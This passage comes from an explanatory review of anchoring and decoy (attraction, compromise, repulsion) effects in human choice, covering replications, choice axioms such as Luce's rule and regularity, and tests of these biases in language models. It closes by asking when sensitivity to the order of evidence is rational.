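The evidence about what people recall is weaker. In *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* (2000), Mussweiler and Strack found that people who had compared Germany's average temperature with a high number were quicker to recognise words connected with summer, while those given a low number were quicker to recognise winter words. FORRT lists one replication, which failed. Harris and colleagues (2019) ran that replication as four experiments, tried another method in a fifth, and found no evidence for selective accessibility in any of them. Štěpán Bahník, who had worked with Strack on the New York experiment, later asked people to give an example from a category straight after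 the comparison question, and found that the anchor did not bring to mind examples associated with it (*Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*).

### A shifted scale

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor could also change the number a person uses to describe an object without changing her impression of it. After she has thought about the weight of a raccoon, 500 kilograms sounds enormous, so she gives a giraffe a lower weight than she otherwise would, even though she imagines the same giraffe.

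*Variations on anchoring* reports that when people estimated a wolf's weight and then a giraffe's, the first estimate changed the second only when both answers were on the same scale. Selective recall is an unlikely explanation, because facts about wolves don't help people guess a giraffe's weight. If thinking about the wolf had made the giraffe seem lighter, the effect should also have appeared on other scales of weight.

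The shift should disappear once the person has used the scale for something else. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested this with 512 people in Prague. A device like a slot machine gave each person a random number between 1 and 1,000 for each of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the person said whether the object was larger or smaller than that many metres. After all 13 comparisons, people estimated the objects' sizes in the same order, so twelve other questions in metres came between each anchor and its estimate.

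The anchors still affected estimates, which were about 234 metres higher after an anchor of 1,000 than after an anchor of 1, an anchoring index of about 0.23. The number people considered immediately before an estimate had little or no effect. A shifted scale can hardly explain this unless people remembered each anchor and thought of it again when they made the estimate. A shifted scale may still explain why one estimate affects the next, but Bahník found that this effect was much smaller than ordinary anchoring.

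*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* compares the theories by varying many conditions in one preregistered project with 1,968 people. Anchoring was stronger when people had to do another mental task at the same time and when the anchors were more extreme. It was weaker when the anchor was less informative about the answer, and among people who felt they knew more about the subject. Rewards for accuracy and hints about the direction of the answer made little or no difference. The results fit adjustment, or an account based on random noise in judgment, better than selective accessibility. However, the small effects of rewards and hints don't support Simmons's explanation, and the time-pressure studies are evidence against the simplest form of adjustment. No single mechanism explains the New York temperatures, the giraffe and Bahník's slot machine, so more than one may be involved.

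### Factual estimates

The effect is much better established than any explanation of it. In the first Many Labs project, published in 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues retested 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Four of the tests used Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, including the one about Everest. The estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by more than one standard deviation on all four, a larger effect than in the original study.

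The anchors in Many Labs, however, gave participants information about the answer. Participants read, for example, that the distance from San Francisco to New York was more than 1,500 miles, or less than 6,000. Both statements are true, and a person who knows little about the distance can reasonably take them as hints. Many Labs shows that anchoring is easy to reproduce, but it can't show how much people would respond to a random number, such as one from a spun wheel.

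*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, reports an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. The effect remained large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. But results varied widely, and anchoring was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it came from a different dimension than the estimate, and when people were rewarded for accuracy. The famous wheel experiment used random anchors, so it belongs to a group of studies in which the effect tends to be smaller. Bahník's results show that random anchors can still work, at least when people compare each one directly with the object they are judging.

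Numbers that just happen to be nearby seem to have very little effect on estimates. In a 2008 study, Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported that people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. But *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* reviews later studies of such incidental anchors and concludes that the evidence doesn't support an effect.

### Prices

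A factual question has a correct answer, but only the buyer can say how much a bottle of wine is worth to her. If an arbitrary number can change that amount, it casts doubt on economists' usual assumption that people know what they want before they see a price.

In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested whether an arbitrary number affects what people will pay. They had 55 business students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, say whether they would buy each of six products at that price, and then state the most they would pay. Some of these answers counted as real purchases. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the 20% with the lowest digits offered about $16. The students still offered more for the better of two similar products. Ariely and colleagues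 called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness".

Others have had trouble finding effects of this size. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, cites Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another experiment by Ariely and colleagues, in which people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. The anchor's effect was much smaller than in the original and was not statistically significant.

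Maniadis and colleagues also calculated how much a single surprising result should convince anyone. If π is the probability that an effect is real before the experiment, 1 − β the chance of detecting a real effect and α the chance of a false alarm, then after one significant result the probability that the effect is real is

$$\frac{(1-\beta)\,\pi}{(1-\beta)\,\pi + \alpha\,(1-\pi)}$$

With π at 10 per cent, a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the answer is 64 per cent. A second, independent success would raise this to about 97 per cent, and a failure would lower it to about 27 per cent. In this calculation, an effect is either present or absent, but a replication can also fail because a real effect is smaller than the first experiment suggested.

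Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of how anchors affect what people would pay for something or accept for it, and found a moderate effect overall, smaller than the early studies had reported. Some of the effects last. Bahník describes an experiment by Yoon and Fong in which anchors influenced the value people put on goods eight weeks later. The evidence supports some anchoring of prices, but not the claim that an arbitrary number can routinely triple what people will pay.

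### Judges and estate agents

In a 1987 study, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale let estate agents inspect a house in Tucson, Arizona, and gave them a ten-page packet of information that differed only in the asking price. In the first experiment, with 21 agents, those who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at about $67,800 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at about $75,200. The difference between these valuations was 41% of the difference between the asking prices, compared with 48% for students who had no experience of selling houses. The sample of agents was too small to show whether experience reduced the effect a little or not at all.

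An asking price is also evidence, because sellers usually know something about their house. Chapman and Johnson (2002) similarly argue that the price of a comparable chair is a sensible starting point for valuing an antique chair, but that it is a mistake to use the price of a chair signed by its designer without allowing for the signature. Northcraft and Neale's agents may have relied too much on the asking price, but it would be wrong to count the whole difference between their estimates as an error.

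The effect on actual sale prices may be much smaller. In 2013, Grace Bucchianeri and Julia Minson analysed more than 14,000 house sales and estimated that an asking price 10 to 20 per cent too high raised the final price by less than $200. The study did not assign asking prices at random, so sellers who asked for more may also have differed in other ways.

*Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a judge who is unsure about a rape case and has just heard the prosecutor demand 34 months in prison. In a 2006 experiment, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had 52 German legal professionals, mostly junior lawyers, roll dice to set the prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case. The experimenters had loaded the dice to total 3 or 9. Those who rolled a 3 gave an average sentence of 5.3 months, and those who rolled a 9 gave 7.8 months. The anchoring index is about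 0.42. The experiment is better evidence of an error than the asking prices, since participants had no reason to think a dice roll carried information about the crime. But the samples were small, and the participants were sentencing an imaginary defendant.

A number seen first also affects experienced judges. In 2001, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich published a study of 167 American federal magistrate judges. In one case, a man had suffered severe injuries in a road accident. Some of the judges first had to rule on a baseless request to dismiss his claim, on the ground that it was worth less than the $75,000 a federal court required. They then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among the judges who had not seen the request.

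Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) combined experiments on numerical decisions in law. According to Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, the average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, and 0.91 in studies without such a control group. The second figure is larger partly because comparing high and low anchors adds the upward shift to the downward one. There were signs of publication bias, so the true effects may be smaller. There was also some preliminary evidence that expertise makes a difference.

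### Language models

Language models also show anchoring, but the classic questions are a poor test for them. A model may have been trained on the correct answers, or on accounts of the wheel experiment that reveal the purpose of the question. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes tests of six openly available models, using alternative questions and anchors to reduce this risk. The researchers examined the probability a model gave to each possible answer, as well as the answer it chose. This can reveal a shift towards the anchor too small to change the final answer. Most effects were in the expected direction, but their size varied a lot between models.

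They also calculated how much of the shift came from the anchor itself. Suppose a prompt contains an anchor and two other parts. A researcher can include both of the other parts, either one, or neither, which makes four versions. She measures how much adding the anchor changes the logarithm of an answer's probability in each version, then averages the four changes. This average, called the anchor's Banzhaf value, keeps the result from depending on one particular wording of the rest of the prompt.

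A language model's susceptibility to anchoring seems to depend more on its confidence than on its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Owusu and Feldman in which models could resist an anchor when they were confident of a wrong answer, while models with low confidence were susceptible even when their answers were accurate. Resistance to an anchor therefore doesn't prove that a model's answer is right. The paper also traces anchoring to particular connections inside the models, which could eventually let developers weaken it directly.

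More reasoning has not reliably reduced anchoring. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), the reasoning version of a model was never less biased than the ordinary version, and a larger reasoning budget did not help. The only change that helped was an instruction to restate the anchor before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions, although one model, DeepSeek-V3, became more anchored. Even if the instruction had no effect and anchoring was equally likely to rise or fall on each question, it would move in the same direction on all five one time in sixteen. The instruction is easy to add, so it is worth testing on more questions.

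Another possible remedy is to ask a model for several estimates instead of one. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that this does not reduce bias in every case, so developers would need to check whether it works for their own model and task.

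## How added options change choices

Adding an option can change how people choose between two others, even if hardly anyone picks the new one. Theories of choice differ in how much of this effect they allow. The term "independence of irrelevant alternatives" covers requirements of very different strength, so it helps to separate them before discussing the experiments.

### Three requirements

The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that every option has a fixed value, v, and that a person chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total value on offer:

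$$P(x; A) = \frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y \in A} v(y)}$$

Here A is the set of available options. If a diner's values are 3 for fish and 2 for steak, she orders fish 60 per cent of the time. When the kitchen adds a pie with a value of 5, she orders fish 30 per cent of the time and steak 20 per cent, but still orders fish one and a half times as often as steak. Under Luce's rule, adding an option never changes this ratio, so a new option reduces the share of every existing option by the same proportion. With only two options, the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers use to train reward models.

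Luce's rule fails when the new option closely resembles an old one. In an example usually credited to the economist Daniel McFadden, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds blue buses on the same route. She doesn't care about the colour, so the two buses have equal values, and the rule keeps the ratio of car trips to red bus trips at 1. It therefore predicts that she will choose each of the three options a third of the time. But a new colour gives her no reason to drive less, so she will presumably keep driving half the time and take each colour of bus a quarter of the time, which doubles the ratio.

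Amos Tversky's 1972 elimination-by-aspects model predicts this correctly. In the model, the commuter thinks of a feature, such as being able to leave whenever she likes, and drops every option that lacks it. Half the time she thinks of a feature that only the car has, and drops both buses together. The other half of the time she drops the car and takes whichever bus comes.

Regularity is a weaker requirement. It demands only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing another one. If B contains everything in A and perhaps more, then for every option x in A,

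$$P(x; A) \ge P(x; B)$$

The sensible commuter satisfies this, because the red bus falls from a half to a quarter and the car stays at a half.

Regularity follows from weak assumptions about choice. Suppose that liking for each option varies between people, or from day to day in one person, in any way that doesn't depend on what else is available. Somebody who likes x best out of three options must also like it best out of any two of them that include x. Adding an option can therefore reduce how often x is chosen but can't increase it. Theorists call models that make this assumption random utility models. Luce's rule is the special case in which the random parts of the utilities are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution. Another random utility model reproduces the sensible commuter's choices by letting her liking for the two buses rise and fall together. A choice pattern that breaks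 Luce's rule may thus still fit a random utility model, but one that breaks regularity fits none.

Kenneth Arrow's condition, from his 1951 work on voting, is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it concerns groups. A method of combining people's rankings satisfies it if the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how each member ranks A against B. Suppose five people give 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second. Three of them rank A, B, C and the other two rank B, C, A, so B wins by 7 points to 6. If those two instead rank B, A, C, then A wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

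The method of counting causes the failure in this example, since nobody added an option or chose inconsistently. An experiment on individual shoppers therefore can't test Arrow's condition.

### Three effects on one pair of beers

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, offered students a choice between two six-packs of beer. One cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and the other cost $2.60 and was rated 70. In the example below, which uses invented shares, half of all shoppers choose each beer, and the shop then adds a third beer.

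| Added beer | Share of $1.80 beer | Share of $2.60 beer | Share of added beer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| $2.65, quality 71 | 46% | 28% | 26% | Similarity |
| $1.80, quality 40 | 58% | 41% | 1% | Attraction |
| $3.40, quality 90 | 37% | 47% | 16% | Compromise |

In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles, as the blue bus does. The beer at $2.65 is almost a copy of the one at $2.60. The ratio between the original two beers' shares changes, which breaks Luce's rule, but neither gains share, so regularity holds.

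In the attraction effect, the added beer costs the same as the $1.80 beer but is worse. The $1.80 beer dominates it, meaning it is at least as good on both attributes and better on one. The $2.60 beer costs more than the added beer, so it does not dominate it. Researchers call the added beer an asymmetrically dominated decoy, the $1.80 beer the target and the $2.60 beer the competitor. The target's share rises from 50 to 58 per cent, which breaks both Luce's rule and regularity.

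The compromise effect favours an option that has become the middle one. Next to a $3.40 beer, the $2.60 beer no longer looks extravagant, and its share rises relative to the $1.80 beer's, which again breaks Luce's rule. But the $2.60 beer's share of all purchases falls from 50 to 47 per cent, so regularity holds. A rise to 54 per cent would have violated regularity.

Attraction also has a weaker form, in which the target gains on the competitor but its overall share does not rise. If the decoy took 12 per cent of purchases, for example, the target might fall to 48 per cent and the competitor to 40. A random utility model can accommodate this result. Researchers use the same name for both forms, so two studies can differ on whether the effect occurred because one counts all choices and the other excludes choices of the decoy.

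### The 1982 experiment

In 1977 Luce could still write that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted. Many researchers had left dominated options out of their tests because Luce's formula makes wrong predictions about them. If nobody ever picks a certain beer over the $1.80 one, the formula gives that beer a value of 0, which predicts that nobody will pick it over the $2.60 one either. But some people would, because it is cheaper than the $2.60 one. Luce had avoided the problem by restricting his formula to sets without dominated options, and later tests often kept the restriction.

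Some habits obviously break regularity. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish becomes more likely to order that dish when the restaurant adds an even more expensive one. Huber and colleagues tested whether regularity would also fail when people had no such rule. They gave 153 business students choices between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic films and television sets, each described by two numbers. They varied the decoy's position, so the same product was the target for some students and the competitor for others.

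The target's share was higher with a decoy than without one in 18 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 9.2 percentage points. One car's share rose from 44 to 66 per cent. The average gain was 16 points for television sets but only 2 for lotteries.

These figures compare different groups of students, but 93 of the students chose again two weeks later, without the decoys. The target's share was 56 per cent with the decoy and 53 per cent without it. Among the 109 choices in which a student switched between the target and the competitor, 63 per cent favoured the target when the decoy was present. Huber and colleagues think the effect was smaller in this comparison because many students repeated their earlier answers.

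Only about 2 per cent of choices in the repeated set went to the decoy, so it took little share from the existing products and any gain in their appeal was visible. Earlier researchers may have found no breach of regularity because an ordinary new product takes customers from the old ones. If it takes 10 points of share from an existing product but adds 9 by making that product more attractive, the share falls by 1 point and regularity appears to hold.

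### Why a poor option might help

Huber and colleagues placed the decoys in four positions, partly to compare explanations. The table uses the beers to show each position and gives the average gain across all six kinds of product.

| Example of decoy | How it compares with the $1.80 beer | Average gain for the target |
|---|---|---|
| $1.80, quality 40 | Worse quality | 13 points |
| $1.80, quality 30 | Much worse quality | 13 points |
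| $2.20, quality 40 | Worse quality and dearer | 8 points |
| $2.20, quality 50 | Dearer | 4 points |

One explanation is that the decoy widens the range of quality people see, but a simple version of this explanation is not enough to account for the results. Without a decoy, the 20-point quality gap between the two beers is the whole range. With a decoy at 40, the gap is only two-thirds of the range, so the competitor's advantage may seem smaller. With a decoy at 30, the gap is only half of the range, so this decoy should have helped the target more than the decoy at 40 did, but the gains were equal.

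A decoy at $2.20 might instead make the 80-cent price difference seem larger by adding a price in between. This worked poorly, and the 4-point gain from the decoy that was worse only in price was not statistically significant.

People might also compare the options in pairs on each attribute and count each option's wins. With the decoy at $2.20 and a quality of 40, the target has three wins, because it beats the decoy on price and quality and the competitor on price. The competitor has two, because it beats both other options on quality. With either of the decoys at $1.80, the target and the competitor have two wins each. Counting wins therefore predicts that the target gains most from the $2.20 decoy. The observed gain was smaller with that decoy than with the $1.80 decoys, although the difference could be due to chance.

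Ease of comparison is a better explanation. Deciding whether 20 points of quality are worth 80 cents is hard, but a rating of 50 is clearly better than a rating of 40 at the same price. Ariely and Wallsten (1995), in *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space*, propose that people actively look for this kind of dominance because it simplifies the decision. When the decoy differs from the target on both price and quality, dominance takes slightly longer to notice, which could explain the smaller gain.

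Itamar Simonson and Tversky suggested another mechanism, called trade-off contrast. Suppose one car gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, a second gets 35 and costs $35,000, and a third gets 36 and costs $42,000. Moving from the first car to the second costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, but moving from the second to the third costs $7,000. Adding the third car makes the second look like a bargain. The second would attract more buyers even though it does not dominate the third, which gets slightly better mileage.

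A shopper may also assume that a shop stocks only what people buy, and so take the decoy as a sign that many customers want cheap beer. In that case the options give her information, and her response to them isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Choosing what one can defend

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, argued that people who can't decide between two options choose the one for which they have the best reason. If a shopper prefers the $1.80 beer because price matters more to her, someone who cares more about quality may disagree, but neither can deny that her beer is better than the decoy. If people want a choice they can defend, the attraction effect should be stronger when they expect to explain themselves.

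Simonson tested this with 372 students. Some chose anonymously, while others learned that a booklet would list their choices under their names and that they might have to justify them in class. The table combines both groups.

| Option | No decoy | It dominates the decoy | Its rival dominates the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, $1.90, quality 65 | 31% | 43% | 19% |
| Beer, $2.80, quality 75 | 69% | 77% | 55% |
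| Car, ride quality 83, 24 mpg | 39% | 62% | 23% |
| Car, ride quality 73, 33 mpg | 61% | 76% | 33% |

All four products gained a larger share of total choices when they dominated a decoy, which again violated regularity. A product's share was higher when it dominated the decoy than when its rival did, and this gap was on average 17 points larger among students who expected to justify their choices.

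After adjusting for how important each student had said the attributes were, Simonson estimated that dominating a decoy multiplied an option's odds of being chosen over an ordinary rival by about 3.2 for the anonymous students and about 5 for the others. Most of the effect was therefore present without an audience. Simonson could reply that people also want to justify a choice to themselves, but this is much harder to test.

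The same idea led him to predict the compromise effect before anyone had demonstrated it. Somebody who doesn't know whether price or quality matters more can defend the middle option as reasonable on both. Across five kinds of product, an option's share was on average about 17.5 percentage points larger when it was in the middle, and nine of the eleven differences were statistically significant.

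The clearest case involved calculator batteries. Students could choose one that lasted 12 hours with a 2 per cent risk of corrosion, or one that lasted 14 hours with a 4 per cent risk. When the page also described an out-of-stock battery that lasted 10 hours with no risk, 66 per cent chose the 12-hour battery. When the out-of-stock battery lasted 16 hours with a 6 per cent risk, only 40 per cent chose the 12-hour one. Nobody could choose the out-of-stock battery, and the two available ones were the same in both cases, so fixed utilities, random or not, can't explain the difference in shares.

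Expecting to justify the choice did not reliably strengthen the compromise effect in this study, although it had done so in a pilot with 147 students. A compromise is safe but not the best on any attribute, so it may be harder to defend than a dominating option. When Simonson asked students to think aloud in a later study, those who chose dominating or middle options tended to reason at greater length and find the decision harder. This fits poorly with the idea that a decoy gives lazy shoppers a short cut, but people who find a decision hard may also be the ones who need help choosing between close options.

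*The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice* (Spektor, Kellen and Klauer, 2022) cites reports of attraction effects in monkeys and even slime mould. Slime mould cannot justify its choices, so either the wish for a defensible choice is only one of several causes, or similar patterns have different causes in different species.

### Pictures, drinks and fruit

A person buying a television usually looks at the screen instead of reading a quality rating of 85. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) tested whether decoys still work when people can see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number. Across 19 studies, they offered choices such as an apple or an orange, with or without a mouldy orange as the decoy, and hotel rooms with photographs of the decor. Some participants tasted cherry and grape drinks and a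 diluted version of one of them. The researchers found no significant attraction effect in any of the studies.

A single study could easily have missed the effect. With 250 people, near the middle of the range of sample sizes, an increase of 9 percentage points from about 50 per cent would reach statistical significance only about three times in ten. But nineteen failures in a row are hard to explain if the effect was as large as Huber and colleagues found.

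The result also depends on whether people who chose the decoy are counted. In the hotel study, the target's share fell from 70 to 67 per cent, but 13 per cent of people chose the decoy. Among those who chose one of the two original rooms, the target's share rose to 77 per cent. With 129 participants, this rise could easily be chance, but it shows that a study can find no breach of regularity and still be compatible with the weaker form of attraction.

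Frederick and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by keeping the options the same and changing only how they showed one attribute. In the gambles, the target was a small chance of a larger prize, and the decoy offered slightly less money at a similar or slightly smaller chance. The experimenters gave the probability as a number or as the shaded part of a wheel. For televisions, they showed picture quality as a rating or as an image.

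| Choice | Form of the attribute | Target without decoy | Target with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, 507 people | Number | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles, 507 people | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, 791 people | Number | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles, 791 people | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions, 240 people | Number | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions, 240 people | Image | 53% | 35% |

In a larger online study of the televisions, with 4,033 people, adding the decoy hardly changed the target's share with numbers, from 29 to 28 per cent. But 16 per cent chose the decoy, probably because many people clicked at random to get back to the web page they were reading. Frederick and colleagues assumed that everyone who chose the decoy was guessing, and that equal numbers of guesses had gone to the other options. With those guesses removed, the decoy raised the target's share from 10 to 23 per cent with numbers and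 lowered it from 8 to 7 per cent with images. This result agrees with the smaller study, but it depends on the assumption about guessing.

The attraction effect can also appear when people supply the numbers themselves. When participants in another study rated the television images before choosing, the decoy raised the target's share of choices from 34 to 41 per cent. When they rated the images afterwards, the rise was 3 points and not significant. But supplying numbers first does not always produce the effect. Participants who estimated the probabilities on the wheel before choosing between gambles showed no attraction effect.

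Attraction appeared in four of the project's five tests that used numbers alone, and in two of the five that added a picture or a verbal description. It appeared in none of the other 27 studies, which used something people could see or experience directly. The failures included a famous example from Dan Ariely's 2008 book *Predictably Irrational*, in which a decoy subscription to *The Economist* raised the share of a class of business students choosing the most expensive offer from 32 to 84 per cent.

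Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried to produce the attraction effect 91 times, across 23 kinds of product, and succeeded only 11 times. If decoys had no effect, four or five significant results would be expected at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the effect probably occurred in some of these cases, but much less often than the power of the studies would suggest. Yang and Lynn also found that pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect considerably smaller.

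### The reply and what came after

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same journal in 2014. They argued that a decoy has little effect if people already strongly prefer either the target or the competitor, if they don't notice that the target dominates the decoy, if they differ widely in how they weigh the attributes, or if they strongly like or dislike the decoy.

This reply seems to apply to several of the 19 studies. Most people, for example, already know whether they prefer apples or oranges. If 80 per cent have made up their minds and the rest are evenly split, a decoy that wins over every undecided person adds only 10 percentage points to an option's share. An even split in the whole group doesn't show that people are indifferent, because half may love apples and the other half oranges. A mouldy orange used as a decoy may also disgust people enough to put them off the fresh one.

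The reply works less well for the gambles and televisions, where the same options produced an attraction effect when described with numbers but not when shown as pictures. Pictures may have strengthened people's preferences or made the dominance harder to see. If so, the effect can still be real, but it matters less in practice because its conditions exclude much of ordinary shopping. Customers often do have preferences, and few products in a shop are plainly worse than the one beside them.

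Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) note the same limit in earlier studies, which had tested the effect only in people who were nearly indifferent between the options. Spektor and colleagues also cite later work in which indifference between the original options seems to matter. A demanding test would first establish each person's preferences, then build the options from them and check that the person can see which option dominates. In 2021, Anna Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett responded to the objections with a study of choices between films, and still found no attraction effect (*A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*).

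Other results show that the attraction effect can occur when options are not presented as numbers. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) describes three online experiments that showed options as points on a scatterplot. Choices between gyms and between bets gave good evidence of attraction, and a third experiment was inconclusive. A scatterplot makes dominance easy to see without numbers, because a point that lies below another on one axis and level with it on the other is visibly worse.

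*Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) distinguishes between visual attributes that vary in quantity, such as the size of a slice of cake, and those that vary in quality, such as the style of a hotel room. People can easily rank two slices by size, but they may disagree about which room's style is better. On this view, Frederick and colleagues were right that representation matters, but the contrast between numbers and pictures was too simple. The attraction effect depends instead on whether people can readily compare the options on the same attribute. The wheels are a problem for this account, since their shaded areas also vary in quantity but the decoys had no effect there.

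### When the decoy helps the competitor

A decoy can also make the target less popular, which Frederick and colleagues call a repulsion effect. In one of their studies, people chose between two brands of bottled water. A decoy with the unappealing name Duck Fart Spring Water reduced the target's share from 70 to 52 per cent. Only 2 per cent chose the decoy, so the competitor's share rose from 30 to about 46 per cent. Like attraction, this repulsion violates regularity, because adding an option increased the competitor's share.

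This was the only statistically significant case among the 19 studies. Even if decoys had no effect, that many tests would produce at least one result significant at the 1 per cent level about one time in six. The diluted grape drink also seemed to hurt the ordinary grape drink, whose share fell from 53 to 39 per cent, but that result narrowly missed significance. Frederick and colleagues suggest that a bad product can make similar products less appealing, as mediocre French food might put a diner off French restaurants.

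Experiments on perception provide stronger evidence. In 2013 Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues asked people to pick the largest of several rectangles, and found that people chose a rectangle more often when the set included a slightly smaller decoy of the same shape. In 2018 Mikhail Spektor, David Kellen and Jared Hotaling arranged the rectangles in a triangle instead of a row and found the opposite effect, called repulsion. The layout could matter because people can compare heights at a glance when shapes stand side by side, but may have to judge each shape as a whole when they are in a triangle.

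Spektor and colleagues then tested whether repulsion also occurs in choices about money. Their 55 participants saw three options arranged in a triangle, each with two partly filled bars, one horizontal and one vertical. In one session, they picked the option with the most filling. In the other, the bars stood for the two equally likely prizes of a lottery, and participants picked the lottery they wanted. An ideal decision-maker would choose the same option in both sessions. Each session had 700 trials, and a camera tracked the participants' eyes.

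To measure the effect, the researchers left out choices of the decoy and calculated

$$\text{relative share of target} = \frac{P(\text{target})}{P(\text{target}) + P(\text{competitor})}$$

Because either of the original options could be the target, a value of 0.5 means the decoy made no difference on average. A value above 0.5 indicates attraction, and a value below 0.5 indicates repulsion. For example, if people choose the target 45 per cent of the time, the competitor 50 per cent and the decoy 5 per cent, the relative share is 0.47.

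The participants showed repulsion with both the bars and the lotteries. They mostly looked at one option as a whole before moving to the next, and repulsion was weaker the more they compared the same bar across options. This supports the idea that attraction needs attribute-by-attribute comparisons, but does not prove it, because the experimenters recorded where people looked but did not tell them where to look. They also excluded 42 of the 97 people who turned up, because of technical problems or poor answers on easy trials.

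Besides the difference in layout, dominance was often subtle in these experiments, with some decoys worse than the target by only 2 per cent of the maximum possible score. People who can't tell which of two similar options is better have no easy reason to choose the target. That would explain why attraction disappears, but not why the competitor gains. People may find two similar options troublesome when they are hard to rank, and so turn to the one that stands apart. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making*, describe attraction as a case of "dominance asymmetry", which again emphasises how clearly the target, but not the competitor, beats the decoy.

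Existing theories have trouble explaining both results. Spektor and colleagues fitted a leading model of these choices, the multi-attribute linear ballistic accumulator. In this model, each option gains support at a constant rate that depends on comparisons with the other options, and the first to reach a threshold is chosen. The model could not reproduce the choices and response times behind the repulsion effect. Spektor and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Liao and others that found both attraction and repulsion within the same task, but the kinds of choice set that produced each effect differed between tasks. Nobody can yet reliably predict from the attributes alone which effect a new decoy will have.

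### Decoys and language models

Researchers usually test language models with the same design they use for people. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) uses a scenario in which a model chooses from two or three options and answers with a letter. Letter answers are easy to score, but adding an option can change the letters or positions of the others, and a model may favour a position whichever option is there. A careful test has to vary the order of the options both with and without the added one.

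Models from OpenAI have shown attraction effects in several tests. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed them when playing recruiters choosing between job candidates. *A Study of Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models in Decision Making* (2026) reports a significant decoy effect in gpt-4o-mini, a small model several generations behind the current flagships. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to 0. At that setting, a model gives nearly the same answer each time it is given the same question, so repeating a question adds little evidence. The strength of the result therefore depends on how many different scenarios they used. The study appeared in a journal for school students and tested only one model, so it reveals little about language models in general.

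Decoys can affect ratings as well as choices. In an experiment on the credibility of search results, larger and newer models were more consistent and better at telling reliable information from misinformation, but they were also more likely to rate a false result higher when more blatant misinformation appeared alongside it. People showed the same effect, though across fewer topics and conditions than the models did.

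Many decoy tests describe the options in short text with a number for each attribute, the format in which people show the attraction effect most reliably. The results may not carry over to images or long written answers, where one option is seldom better than another in every respect.

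## When sensitivity to order or to the option set is a mistake

A juror whose verdict depends on which witness spoke last seems to have made a mistake. The usual argument is that what she should believe depends only on her total evidence. The order of the testimony adds nothing to that evidence, so her final belief should be the same in either order. Bayes' rule meets this requirement, but the argument applies equally to a juror who weighs evidence in some other way.

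A similar argument applies to a shopper who switches from one beer to another because the shop has added a third, worse beer. Which of the first two is better for her depends only on their qualities, which the third beer doesn't change. Her preference between them should therefore stay the same, as IIA requires.

### When the order is evidence

The order of the items does add evidence if the person who chose it knew something relevant. Suppose a guidebook praises two hotels in similar words, and its editor puts the better one first 80 per cent of the time. A traveller who knows only this should be 80 per cent confident that the first hotel is better. If the editor instead lists hotels alphabetically, the traveller should be 50 per cent confident.

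Bayes' rule can treat the order, O, as one more piece of evidence alongside the items themselves, E. For two rival hypotheses A and B, the likelihood ratio becomes

$$\frac{P(E, O \mid A)}{P(E, O \mid B)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(O \mid E, A)}{P(O \mid E, B)}$$

The last fraction is the contribution of the order. It equals 1 when the order has nothing to do with which hypothesis is true, as when a coin toss decides the order. It differs from 1 when, for example, a lawyer with a weak case tends to put his worst witness in the middle.

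The jurors in the safe case did not know that the version of the file they read had been chosen at random. Some may have assumed, wrongly, that the writer had saved the decisive material for the end. If so, it was reasonable for them to give the later material more weight.

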